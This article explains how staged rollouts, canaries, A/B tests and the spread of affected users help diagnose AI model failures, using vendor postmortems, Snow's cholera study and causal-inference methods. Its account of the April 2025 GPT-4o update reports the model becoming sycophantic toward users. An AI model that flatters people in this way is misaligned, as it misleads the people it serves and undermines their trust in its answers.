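# Staged Rollouts, A/B Tests and Affected-User Patterns as Evidence About the Causes of AI Model Failures

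## Why users of one AI model can see different behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models through chat apps, coding tools, social media bots and the programming interface (API) that outside developers use. When one of these products goes wrong, it often does so for only some of its users. One group gets flattery, broken code or forgetful answers, while another group, which believes it is using the same model, notices nothing. Investigators can use that pattern as evidence about the cause. To interpret it, they need to know what can differ between two users of the same model and why each user got one setup rather than another.

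A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are normally the same for every user of a given model version. The deployment configuration is everything around the weights that shapes an answer. A request passes through most of this configuration before the user gets a reply.

### The path of a request

Differences can start in the client program, the app or tool on the user's device, which decides how much of the earlier conversation to send with each new message. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding tool, Claude Code, so that a session left idle for over an hour would drop the model's older reasoning once, which made the session cheaper to resume. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Exposure to the bug therefore depended on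 working habits, since only people who left a session idle for over an hour triggered it.

Users of the same model may also have different system prompts, which are instructions that the operator places before the user's text and that the user usually never sees. From 16 to 20 April 2026, Claude Code's system prompt included an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effects, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Developers who used the same models through the API wrote their own system prompts or used none, so their requests did not include that instruction.

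A personality setting, where a product has one, commonly works the same way. The user picks a tone from a menu, and the software adds a matching instruction to the model's input. Memory adds facts or preferences from earlier conversations. Two people can therefore type identical words and send the model quite different input. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

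The client also sends an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Claude Code has a default that users can override. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered that default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The default did not apply to anyone who had set the level by hand.

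The company's router picks the server that handles each request, and in some products it also picks among several models. Routing can concentrate a fault on a few people. In August 2025 a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had landed on the wrong kind of server, its follow-up messages tended to go there too. If the error had struck each request independently, nearly everyone would have encountered it occasionally.

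The server then runs the weights over the input, computes a probability for every possible next token, and draws one at random, usually after discarding the least likely. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same request can get a good answer and then a bad one, so a single bad answer is weak evidence that anything has changed. Serving software and hardware can also affect the output. Anthropic, which runs Claude on three families of chips, traced one of its 2025 failures to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the draw, and it appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together). Whether a user was affected could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the same moment.

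### How a change reaches some users first

Companies rarely change any of these layers for everyone at once. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that Google's engineers, after years of outages, came to assume that every new release may contain bugs, so they try it on a small part of the service first.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation against the rest of the service, the control. The part that receives the change is the canary. Engineers choose its size, and a load balancer or similar device routes requests to it. Users have no say in this and typically aren't told. In the chapter's example, a release gets 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests. The error rate across the whole service is then 1%, which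 may be impossible to tell from background errors. If the engineers separate the figures by version, they see one version failing 20% of requests and the other hardly any.

In a staged rollout, the company releases a change to a growing share of users or servers and decides the size and order of the steps. The order may be random, or it may follow regions, server groups or subscription plans. If it follows one of these, the early cohort (a group that shares an exposure or an attribute) differs from the late one in more than the change. A soak period is a wait at one stage, long enough for slow faults to appear. During this wait, the first recipients remain the only ones with the change. After its problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

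A feature flag is a switch that turns a change on or off for chosen users without a new software release. The company writes the rule for choosing them, which can name individual accounts, countries, paying customers, its own staff or a random percentage. Staff can be an unreliable test group because their settings may differ from customers'. An unrelated server experiment that ran only inside Anthropic helped hide the Claude Code memory bug from its engineers, who were testing a slightly different product from the one customers had.

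In an A/B test, the company decides which users are eligible and randomly assigns each of them a version. OpenAI runs such a test on a small number of users before it releases an update to a ChatGPT model. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and it does make a similar comparison, but the assignment may be less random. According to the same chapter, a canary that runs on particular machines may differ from its control because the machines differ. Opt-in trials are even less random, since users choose whether to join. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, and volunteers for a phase like that are unlikely to resemble the average ChatGPT user.

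Rollback returns the service to an earlier version. The company decides this too, generally for everyone, but it takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o. For a client program, the timing also depends partly on the user's device. Anthropic fixed the idle-session bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, but copies that had not yet updated still ran the old code.

### Natural experiments and the water of south London

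How much a comparison between cohorts can prove depends on how users were assigned to them. In a randomised experiment, the experimenter assigns users by chance with known probabilities, so apart from luck the groups differ only in what they received. A correlation without random assignment does not provide that assurance. Suppose that users who turn the effort setting up report more failures than users who leave it alone. High effort may cause the failures, or people may turn it up when their problems are hard, and the model fails more often on hard problems at any setting. Difficulty is then a confounder, a factor linked to both exposure and failure that can make a harmless change appear to cause failures.

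A natural experiment lies between the two. Something unrelated to the outcome determined who was exposed, but nobody arranged it to study that outcome.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to define a natural experiment. The British framework announced in the University of Glasgow's *New framework for natural experiments* (2025) covers any event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups. A summary from the NIHR, the health research institute that supported the framework, defends this breadth by arguing that "as-if randomised" is hard to define or apply. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, also dislikes the phrase "as if random", but for a different reason. In her definition, the researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment and does not know how it works, and an external factor gives every unit some chance of landing in either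 group. She points out that this kind of chance does not make the groups comparable. If a fan blows on an alphabetical stack of job applications and someone picks the ones that fall, names near the top are picked more often, and surnames are correlated with ethnicity and many other traits. A load balancer that picks servers by an arbitrary rule may also produce groups that are not comparable. Titiunik puts a lottery run by someone else in a separate category, provided that the researcher knows the odds. An outsider who learned exactly how a company had assigned users in an A/B test would be in the same stronger position as that researcher.

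The strict requirement, that the sorting had nothing to do with the outcome, is the one worth keeping when diagnosing a product, because without it all the confounders remain. It is also the hardest to verify.

The classic case comes from London in 1854, where the physician John Snow was trying to show that cholera spread through drinking water. Two companies supplied much of the south of the city. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew its water from the Thames at Battersea Fields, where the river carried London's sewage. The Lambeth Company had moved its works upstream of the sewage, to Thames Ditton, in 1852. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), Snow explained why the division between their customers was close to random. The companies had once competed street by street, so both had pipes in the same roads, and each house's supplier depended on a choice an owner or occupier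 had made in those days, before the clean water from Thames Ditton was available. Next-door neighbours often had different suppliers, each company served rich and poor, and Snow wrote that most residents did not know which water they had.

Snow and a colleague found out which company supplied water to the houses where people had caught fatal cholera. Where residents could not name their company, Snow tested the water for salt, because Southwark and Vauxhall's had about forty times as much as Lambeth's. For the first four weeks of the epidemic, he counted 286 deaths in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 14 in houses supplied by Lambeth. Such counts mean little without a denominator, the number exposed. Snow used a return to Parliament, which listed 40,046 houses for Southwark and Vauxhall and 26,107 for Lambeth. The rates were therefore 71 and 5 deaths per 10,000 houses, a rate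 ratio (one cohort's rate divided by the other's) of about 13. A table in the University of East Anglia's *Snow's "Grand Experiment"* gives the rates over the first seven weeks as 315 and 37, with 59 in the rest of London.

These figures cover all the houses each company supplied, including whole districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall served, but the argument from neighbours applies only to the mixed streets. Snow knew this but lacked house counts for the smaller areas. He later obtained them, with some errors and omissions, and his 1856 paper, *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, reported a much higher death rate among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers in every mixed subdistrict. He also had a check from before the change, the epidemic of 1849, when both companies sold foul water. The districts that later got some of the Lambeth Company's cleaner water suffered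 slightly more in that epidemic than those that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied alone, so a healthier population is probably not what protected them in 1854.

Modern critics Koch and Denike have challenged Snow's 1856 analysis. Coleman replies in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* (2023) that they used an unsuitable statistical test and altered the original data. His analysis in *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow’s 1854 South London ‘Grand Experiment’* supports Snow's conclusion about water.

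The gap between the companies narrowed as the epidemic went on, to roughly five to one in its last ten weeks. Snow's explanation was that once cholera was common, it also reached Lambeth's customers in other ways, such as through contact with the sick. Similar leakage happens in software. Google describes a client whose first request goes to the canary and whose second, altered by the canary's reply, goes to the control. Some of the problems caused by the canary are then counted in the control's figures, so the measured difference between the two is smaller than the true one.

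### What identical weights imply

If two cohorts of users send the same input to the same model weights, a stable difference in their failure rates must come from something other than the weights or the input. Because the model's outputs are sampled, two users may get different results by chance, but chance differences average out over many thousands of requests.

Anthropic's trouble in spring 2026 fits the inference well. The company could quickly confirm that the API was not at fault, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were not either. That left what Claude Code added around the model, and Anthropic eventually traced the trouble to three changes there: the effort default, the deletion of old reasoning and the line about length.

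The weak point is "the same input". Write $x$ for what a user asks, $w$ for the weights and $d$ for the deployment configuration. A cohort's failure rate is then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{cohort}) = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{cohort}) \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid x, w, d)$$

The first factor under the sum is the mix of requests that the cohort sends, which can by itself make failure rates differ. For example, a model might fail on 10% of long coding tasks and 1% of everything else. If long coding tasks make up 40% of one cohort's requests and 10% of another's, the overall failure rates are 4.6% and 1.9%, a ratio of 2.4, even though both cohorts use the same product. An engineer can avoid this problem by sending a fixed set of test requests through both configurations, as Anthropic did when it removed prompt lines one by one, but ordinary users' requests are rarely matched in this way.

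Users of the same product can also be using different weights, because companies may update a model without changing its name. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. Each involved new post-training, the later phase of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and so changed the model's weights. The sycophantic update began to roll out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began rolling back the update. Two people using GPT-4o at the same time on that Thursday or Monday could therefore have been using different weights.

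A failure that affects only some users of a model can originate in the weights even when all users have identical weights. Comparing affected and unaffected users can identify what differs between them, but that difference is not necessarily the origin of the fault. For example, training can leave a model with a flaw that appears only under a particular instruction, so only users with that instruction in their prompt will see the failure.

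## How the pattern of affected users separates rival causes

A cluster of failures in one cohort supports a particular cause only if the other plausible causes would have produced a different pattern. If curt answers come mainly from a phone app, the app looks guilty. It looks less guilty if phone users also have a different system prompt, or have always asked shorter questions. An investigator can avoid much of this confusion by working in a fixed order:

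1. List the rival causes, including the dull ones. Users may have started asking for harder things, or a popular post may have prompted people to report failures that were always there. More than one cause may be at work.
2. Write down which users each cause should affect and which it should spare, before looking at who complained.
3. Count the failures in each cohort, along with the number of users or requests exposed.
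4. Compare the counts with each prediction, and work out how surprising they would be if that cause were the true one.

The second step is the easiest to skip. Someone who already suspects the app can explain almost any pattern afterwards. They can call failures in the browser a separate problem and assume that phone users who reported nothing didn't notice. Writing down a prediction beforehand makes this harder.

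The table gives the usual predictions for a single cause acting alone.

| Rival cause | Users it should affect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Everyone on the new model version, fairly evenly across product surfaces and regions | People on the same version, sending similar requests through another surface, see no change |
| System prompt | Everyone on the surface that uses the prompt, but not API developers who write their own | The failure also appears through the API without that prompt |
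| Memory | Users with memory on, perhaps more so if they have a lot stored | Users with memory off fail just as often |
| Router | A scattered share of requests, or a few users repeatedly if routing is sticky | Requests that took the normal route fail just as often |
| Serving bug | Requests that reach servers running the faulty software, sometimes only under certain loads | Servers still on the old software fail just as often |
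| Hardware | Requests that run on one type of chip, whichever product they came from | Other chips give the same failure rate |
| Client program | Users of one app or one version of it | Other clients show the same failure |
| Change in what users ask | Users with the new kind of task, on old and new versions alike | A fixed set of test requests also gets worse results than before |

Some of these predictions overlap. For example, a new system prompt and a new client version can both confine a failure to one app. In August 2025, a faulty setting on some Anthropic servers that used Google's TPU chips occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The fault affected Anthropic's own API but not customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. Both a serving bug and a hardware fault would fit that pattern, so an outsider could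 not have told which was the cause from the pattern alone.

The assumption of a single cause can also be wrong. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, each affecting a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and reports that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. An investigator who assumed a single cause might have suspected new model weights, which would also be expected to affect users broadly, but new weights were not responsible. Counting each symptom separately might have helped, because forgetfulness should have been more common in sessions that had been idle, while a general drop in intelligence should have varied with the effort setting.

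The prediction for new weights is the least reliable in the table, because it fails for any flaw that appears only under a particular instruction or setting.

### How much a cluster proves

The rate ratio measures how strongly failures concentrate. If a cohort has a share $s$ of the traffic and $k$ of the $n$ failures, then

$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{k/s}{(n-k)/(1-s)}$$

Suppose that 6 of 8 failures fall in one cohort. The cohort's failure rate per request is 3 times that of other users if it sends half of all requests, and 57 times if it sends 5% of them.

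How widespread a fault appears depends on whether the denominator counts requests or users. The routing error that began in August 2025 affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, but Anthropic estimated that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Someone who sends hundreds of messages has more chances to encounter a fault than someone who sends three. A count of affected users can therefore make heavy users look more vulnerable even when every request carries the same risk.

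A rate ratio describes the data. To compare two explanations of the data, an investigator needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed pattern if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{explanation 1})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{explanation 2})}$$

Take the 8 failures again, with 6 in one cohort. One explanation is that something about the cohort makes its failure rate nine times that of everyone else. The rival is that failures are spread evenly, so that the cohort gets them in proportion to its traffic. Under the even spread, the probability that any given failure falls in the cohort is simply $s$. Under the ninefold rate it is

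$$p = \frac{9s}{9s + (1-s)}$$

which comes to 0.9 for a cohort with half the traffic and 0.321 for a cohort with 5%. The binomial formula then gives the probability of exactly 6 in 8 as $28\,p^6(1-p)^2$, where 28 is the number of ways to choose which 6 of the 8 failures fall in the cohort.

| Cohort's share of traffic | Probability if spread evenly | Probability if rate is ninefold | Likelihood ratio |
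|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $28 \times 0.5^6 \times 0.5^2 = 0.109$ | $28 \times 0.9^6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.149$ | about 1.4 |
| 5% | $28 \times 0.05^6 \times 0.95^2 = 0.00000039$ | $28 \times 0.321^6 \times 0.679^2 = 0.014$ | about 36,000 |

The same 6 in 8 is nearly worthless as evidence in the large cohort and overwhelming in the small one. The reason is easier to see after some algebra, which reduces the likelihood ratio to

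$$\frac{9^6}{(1+8s)^8}$$

With half the traffic in the cohort, each failure inside it multiplies the ratio by 1.8 and each failure outside divides it by 5. The failures inside are weak evidence for a ninefold rate, because an even spread would put half of all failures there anyway, while the two outside are strong evidence against it. With 5% of the traffic in the cohort, each failure inside multiplies the ratio by 6.4 and each failure outside divides it by only 1.4. Under an even spread, less than half a failure out of 8 would be expected inside, so 6 would be very unlikely by chance. Failures outside are expected under either explanation, since 95% of the traffic is there.

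A cohort can also be too small. If the ninefold rate applies to a cohort with 1% of traffic, about half the time none of 8 failures will occur in it, and exactly one would give a likelihood ratio of only about 5. In the 5% cohort, a ninefold rate would typically produce 2 or 3 of the 8 failures, and 3 would give a ratio of about 49. In the 50% cohort, the typical result is 7, with a ratio of about 12. A small cohort therefore separates rival causes well when failures occur in it, but an investigator may have to wait for more failures before any do.

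A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations. Even if the failure rate in the 5% cohort were nine times the rate elsewhere, the probability of exactly 6 of the 8 failures falling in that cohort would be only 1.4%. A 57-fold rate would fit the data about 22 times better. The likelihood ratio of 36,000 is a reason to abandon the even spread, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is ninefold.

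How much to believe the explanation that the data favour depends on how plausible it was beforehand. The odds after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 against an explanation, a likelihood ratio of 36,000 would make them 36 to 1 in favour, while a ratio of 1.4 would barely change them.

The arithmetic assumes that the failures are independent. If six of the eight came from one person retrying the same broken request, the sample contains closer to three independent failures. The arithmetic also assumes that the investigator picked the cohort before looking at the failures. An automated search over hundreds of attributes will find some clusters by chance.

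### When cohorts differ in more than one way

Even when one cohort clearly fails more often, the investigator has to find out what about the cohort explains the difference.

The standard method is the method of difference, which comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. It compares a case where the phenomenon occurs with one where it does not. If the two cases otherwise differ in only one respect, that difference is the cause or an indispensable part of it. A controlled experiment is an attempt to construct such a pair, and so is a before-and-after comparison, such as dipping blue litmus paper into a liquid and seeing it turn red.

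The main objection is that real groups of users usually differ in more than one way. People with the newest version of an app may also be more likely to pay for a subscription, have memory turned on, and use the product for work. Any of these could explain why they see more failures.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, replied that it matters very little whether the cases differ in only one respect. If they differ in several, the comparison still shows that at least part of the cause lies among those differences, and later comparisons can narrow it down. People could discover that drinking wine causes intoxication before they knew that the alcohol was responsible. Similarly, an investigator who finds that failures are associated with a phone app has learned something useful, even before knowing whether the prompt, the memory feature or the client program causes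 them.

Mackie's reply requires the investigator to assume that the list of differences leaves out nothing relevant. With litmus paper, repetition makes this assumption safer, because an unnoticed change is unlikely to coincide with every dip. Repetition gives less protection in a software product. If the company gives a new client to subscribers first, each new day of data will mix the effects of the client and the subscription in the same way, and a million more requests won't separate them.

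The method also doesn't show that the factors shared by the two cases are irrelevant, and Mackie is explicit that it only locates a cause among their differences. If both cohorts use the same new weights, comparing them can't rule out the weights as a cause.

An investigator can separate factors that usually occur together by crossing them, which means finding or creating cases that have each factor without the other. Suppose that people with a new client and memory on have failures, while people with an old client and memory off do not. Either difference could be responsible. If people with the old client and memory on also have failures, and people with the new client and memory off do not, memory becomes the more likely cause. Mackie works through the same arrangement in abstract form and adds that such results do not conclusively disprove a role for the other factor, but they remove the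 reason for believing in it.

Ordinary traffic often contains some of these in-between cases, such as subscribers who never update their apps or users who have turned memory off. But these people may differ from other users in other ways too, so it is safer for an engineer to create the missing cases.

### Replaying the same requests

An engineer can send the same saved requests through both configurations, using the same weights, so that the mix of requests doesn't differ. The engineer can also send them through the old and new weights under one configuration.

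An engineer replaying failed requests needs to run them under both the old and the new configuration, because a request that failed once may have had only a 2% chance of failing and will probably succeed when rerun with nothing changed. If the engineer reruns such requests only under the old configuration, nearly all of them will succeed, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the new configuration was at fault. Running too few replays can cause the opposite error, making a faulty configuration look sound. At a true failure rate of 2%, 100 replays have a 13% chance of showing no failures, and it takes about 150 to bring that chance down to 5%.

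A replay also loses some of the original circumstances. In a long conversation, the user's later messages responded to the model's earlier answers, and may make no sense if the replay produces different answers. Some faults depend on what else the server is doing. The compiler bug in Anthropic's 2025 incidents appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict its engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so the real requests available for replay may overrepresent people who complain.

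Anthropic's tests in April 2026 are a small example of crossing. On the day it released a new model, Opus 4.7, the company also added an instruction to Claude Code to keep answers short. People using that model in Claude Code therefore had no earlier period without the instruction to compare with. But Anthropic found a 3% drop in its prompt tests on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The drop on Opus 4.6 is evidence that the prompt could do harm without the new weights. However, this evidence comes from one evaluation, and Anthropic had found no drop in several weeks of tests before the release.

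### Interaction between weights and configuration

Crossing can also show that neither factor is enough by itself. Suppose that a company trains new weights and writes a new configuration, and that engineers measure the failure rate for every combination:

| | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **New weights** | 0.1% | 2% |

This is an interaction, because the two changes cause the failure only in combination. The team that wrote the configuration could have tested it on the old weights, and the team that trained the new weights could have tested them under the old configuration. Both teams would have found nothing wrong, and both results would have been accurate.

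An investigator who arrives later may see only part of the table. If everyone already has the new weights and the new configuration is still reaching users in stages, the investigator can only compare a rate of 0.1% without the new configuration to 2% with it. The rate ratio of 20 suggests that the configuration is the cause. If everyone already has the new configuration and the new weights are still reaching users in stages, the same ratio suggests that the weights are the cause. Each comparison correctly shows that one change matters given the other, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the other change doesn't matter.

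Rolling back either the new weights or the new configuration returns the failure rate to 0.1%, so rollback cannot single out one of them as the cause. The blame cannot be divided into percentages either. Together the two changes add 1.9 percentage points of failure, and removing either one eliminates all 1.9, so each would get 100% of the blame. Asking whether the weights or the configuration caused the failures wrongly assumes that only one of them did.

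The size of the interaction is the effect of the new configuration on the new weights, minus its effect on the old weights:

$$(2\% - 0.1\%) - (0.1\% - 0.1\%) = 1.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

An interaction is harder to identify when each change does some harm by itself. Suppose that the new weights alone raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the new configuration alone raised it to 0.3%. Both changes together should give 0.7% if the effects add, or 1.5% if they multiply. An observed rate of 1.5% would therefore count as an interaction if the effects are assumed to add, but not if they are assumed to multiply, so an investigator should state which assumption they are using. The choice makes no difference for the figures in the table, because both assumptions predict 0.1% for the combination.

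An average can hide an interaction. Suppose 5% of the people on the new weights have the new configuration and fail at a rate of 2%, while the other 95% fail at the normal rate of 0.1%. The overall failure rate for the new weights is then 0.195%, about twice the old weights' rate of 0.1%, which could be mistaken for a mild general decline.

To find an interaction between the weights and the configuration, an investigator needs data on all four combinations of old and new versions. If a company releases both changes at once to the same people, it has live data only for the old weights with the old configuration and the new weights with the new configuration. The investigator then can't tell from that data whether the weights, the configuration or the pair is responsible. Engineers inside the company can fill in the missing combinations by replay if they have kept the old weights.

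Ten prompt lines, each present or absent, make 1,024 possible prompts. Removing one line at a time from the full prompt takes only eleven tests, including one of the full prompt, and will find any line that a harmful combination needs. This method suits the April 2026 case, because Anthropic says the length instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each line by itself would miss such a combination.

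Removing single lines can also mislead, because causes can be redundant. If either of two lines is enough to cause the failure, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. Mackie discusses a barn that lightning strikes just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette end into the straw. Either one would have burned the barn without the other. An engineer who suspects a case like this has to remove lines in pairs or groups.

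### The trigger of a failure and the source of the tendency

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), Mill thought that the cause of an effect is, strictly speaking, the whole set of factors, some present and some absent, that together are enough for it. People who investigate failures usually want to name a single cause instead.

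Mackie tried to explain what people mean when they pick out one factor anyway. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit was not sufficient, since there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. They also know that it was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. Their claim is that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was sufficient, and that no other sufficient set was present. Mackie called such a part an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. If $A$ is the short circuit, $X$ the conditions that had to accompany it, and $Y$ all the other ways for the fire to start, the fire happens exactly when

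$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

Mackie wrote about conditions that guarantee an effect, but a language model with random sampling may fail on only 2% of requests. His analysis still applies if "sufficient" means sufficient for the higher failure rate. In the table of weights and configurations, the new weights and the new configuration are both INUS conditions of the 2% rate, and the four numbers give no reason to call either one more of a cause than the other.

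The absence of a factor can also help cause a failure. The compiler bug of 2025 existed before anyone noticed its effects. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a different problem, which accidentally hid this bug too, much as a sprinkler would have stopped Mackie's fire. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the original problem, and wrong results began to appear on TPUs. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Removing the workaround was the trigger, the event or condition that brought the failure out. The source, which gave the system its tendency to fail, was an older fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Anthropic eventually replaced that method with an exact one.

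Which factor an investigator names as the cause also depends on which cases they are comparing. Mackie points out that "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can be two questions. It can mean why he has cancer now when he did not before, and the answer may be exposure to radiation. It can also mean why he developed cancer when other men with the same exposure did not, and then radiation can't be the answer, because they were all exposed. Mackie calls the range of cases under comparison the causal field.

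The same applies to an AI product. Suppose a model gets new weights, and afterwards only users who have chosen a certain tone setting see a failure. The tone setting explains why the failure affects these users and not others on the same model, since they all share the weights. But these users have had the same setting all year, so the new weights explain why they started seeing the failure this month. Two engineers could disagree about the cause while each correctly answers a different question.

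Mackie thought it arbitrary to call one indispensable factor the main cause and another secondary. That seems right for a single failure, but the difference between trigger and source matters to an engineer who wants to know what will happen after a fix. Another of Mackie's examples suggests how to test for that difference. Eating sweets is part of one set of conditions that leads to tooth decay, but teeth can decay without it, whereas the yellow fever virus is part of every set of conditions that leads to yellow fever, which is why people call it *the* cause.

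An engineer can look for a similar asymmetry by testing more than the four combinations. Keeping the new weights, they can reword the suspect instruction, replace it with others of similar meaning, or move it from the system prompt to the user's message. They can then try the original instruction on several other models. If many different instructions cause the failure with the new weights and none do with the old, the tendency is in the weights and the original instruction was one of many triggers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a somewhat similar case, in which one personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the creature metaphors came from a reward used in training. If instead the same instruction causes the failure across models, the problem is the instruction.

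The two findings require different repairs. If the instruction was the source, deleting it is quick and solves the problem. If the source is in the weights, deleting the instruction protects only the people who had it in their prompts, and the failure will return whenever an operator or a user writes something similar.

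## Searching many attributes for what affected users share

Sometimes users complain, no obvious change coincides with the complaints, and the investigator has only a log that records dozens of attributes for each request, such as the client build, region, server cluster, chip and subscription plan. A computer can then check whether each attribute is linked to failure. Engineers developed the main methods for this to diagnose crashing programs, falling advertising revenue and broken servers, where a failure is usually easy to recognise. A bad answer from a language model is harder to recognise, which complicated OpenAI's search for a fault in its coding tool, Codex, in October 2025.

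### Statistical debugging

Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, studied ordinary programs that send back a report on each run. A report records whether the run failed and which of many thousands of conditions, such as "this variable is zero", were true at some point. The simplest score for a condition $P$ is the failure rate among runs in which it was true:

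$$\text{Failure}(P) = \frac{F(P)}{F(P) + S(P)}$$

Here $F(P)$ and $S(P)$ are the numbers of failing and successful runs in which $P$ was true. A high score can mislead, because a program may reach the line where it checks $P$ only after something else has gone wrong. The researchers therefore also calculated the failure rate among all runs that checked the condition, whether it turned out true or false, and subtracted it:

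$$\text{Context}(P) = \frac{F(P \text{ checked})}{F(P \text{ checked}) + S(P \text{ checked})}$$

$$\text{Increase}(P) = \text{Failure}(P) - \text{Context}(P)$$

Suppose a coding tool fails in 3% of all sessions, but in 20% of those long enough for it to summarise the conversation. Half of the summaries use a short format, and those sessions also fail 20% of the time. The tool chooses a format only when it summarises, so the short format's Context is 20% and its Increase is zero, even though its failure rate is well above the overall 3%. Every session either includes a summary or doesn't, so summarising has a Context of 3% and an Increase of 17 percentage points.

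Liblit and colleagues kept a condition only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase lay entirely above zero. They then had to rank the survivors. In Moss, a program that detects plagiarism in software, ranking by the number of failing runs put a condition at the top that was true in 5,045 failing runs but also in 22,554 successful ones. Ranking by Increase favoured conditions that almost guaranteed failure but covered very few cases, 23 failing runs for the first on the list. The researchers called the first kind a super-bug predictor, because it mixes failures from several bugs, and the second a sub-bug predictor, because it captures only part of one bug. Their final score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, which is high only if both are high:

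$$\text{Importance}(P) = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Increase}(P)} + \dfrac{\log(\text{all failing runs})}{\log F(P)}}$$

The top condition under this score was true in 1,585 failing runs and no successful ones.

Many conditions describe the same bug, so the algorithm takes the top-ranked one, discards every run in which it was true, and ranks the remaining conditions again. This moves conditions that describe rarer bugs up the ranking. For Rhythmbox, a music player, the Increase test cut 857,384 conditions to 537, and the repeated ranking cut those to 15.

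The researchers also planted nine bugs in Moss to test the method. Two never caused a failure in the data. The first eight conditions on the final list included a strong predictor of each of the other seven. Across the programs they studied, between 10 and 40 failing runs were enough to isolate a bug. If a bug causes failures in one run in a thousand, collecting 20 failures would take about 20,000 runs.

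The method needs only a label of success or failure for each run. One of the planted bugs produced wrong output without a crash, so the researchers labelled those runs by comparing their output with that of a correct version of Moss. An engineer investigating a language model rarely has a correct version to compare with.

### Explaining a change in a total

A company may notice a problem only as a fall in a total, such as the number of tasks users complete. *Adtributor* (Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool built at Microsoft for the equivalent problem in advertising, when revenue differs sharply from its forecast. The tool breaks the total down by one attribute at a time and gives each value of that attribute two scores.

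The first is explanatory power, the share of the overall change that occurred in that value. If $F$ and $A$ are the forecast and actual totals, and $F_i$ and $A_i$ are those for value $i$, then

$$\text{explanatory power}_i = \frac{A_i - F_i}{A - F}$$

The second, surprise, measures how far the value's share of the total moved from the forecast. With $p = F_i/F$ and $q = A_i/A$,

$$\text{surprise}_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(p \log\frac{2p}{p+q} + q \log\frac{2q}{p+q}\right)$$

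In the researchers' example, revenue was forecast at $100 but came to $50. Data centre X was expected to bring in $94 and brought in $47. Mobile phones and tablets were expected to bring in $25 each, but phones brought in $1 and tablets brought in nothing. The surprise figures below are calculated from the formula using base-2 logarithms.

| Attribute | Values that account for the drop | Explanatory power | Surprise |
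|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | X | 94% | 0 |
| Advertiser | Three of four advertisers | 102% | 0.04 |
| Device | Mobile and tablet | 98% | 0.21 |

Data centre X has high explanatory power only because nearly all the revenue always passed through it. Its share was 94% before and after, so its surprise is zero. A mistake that stopped ads from appearing on phones and tablets would produce exactly these figures, and the tool would correctly pick out the device. (The advertisers exceed 100% because the fourth one's revenue rose slightly.)

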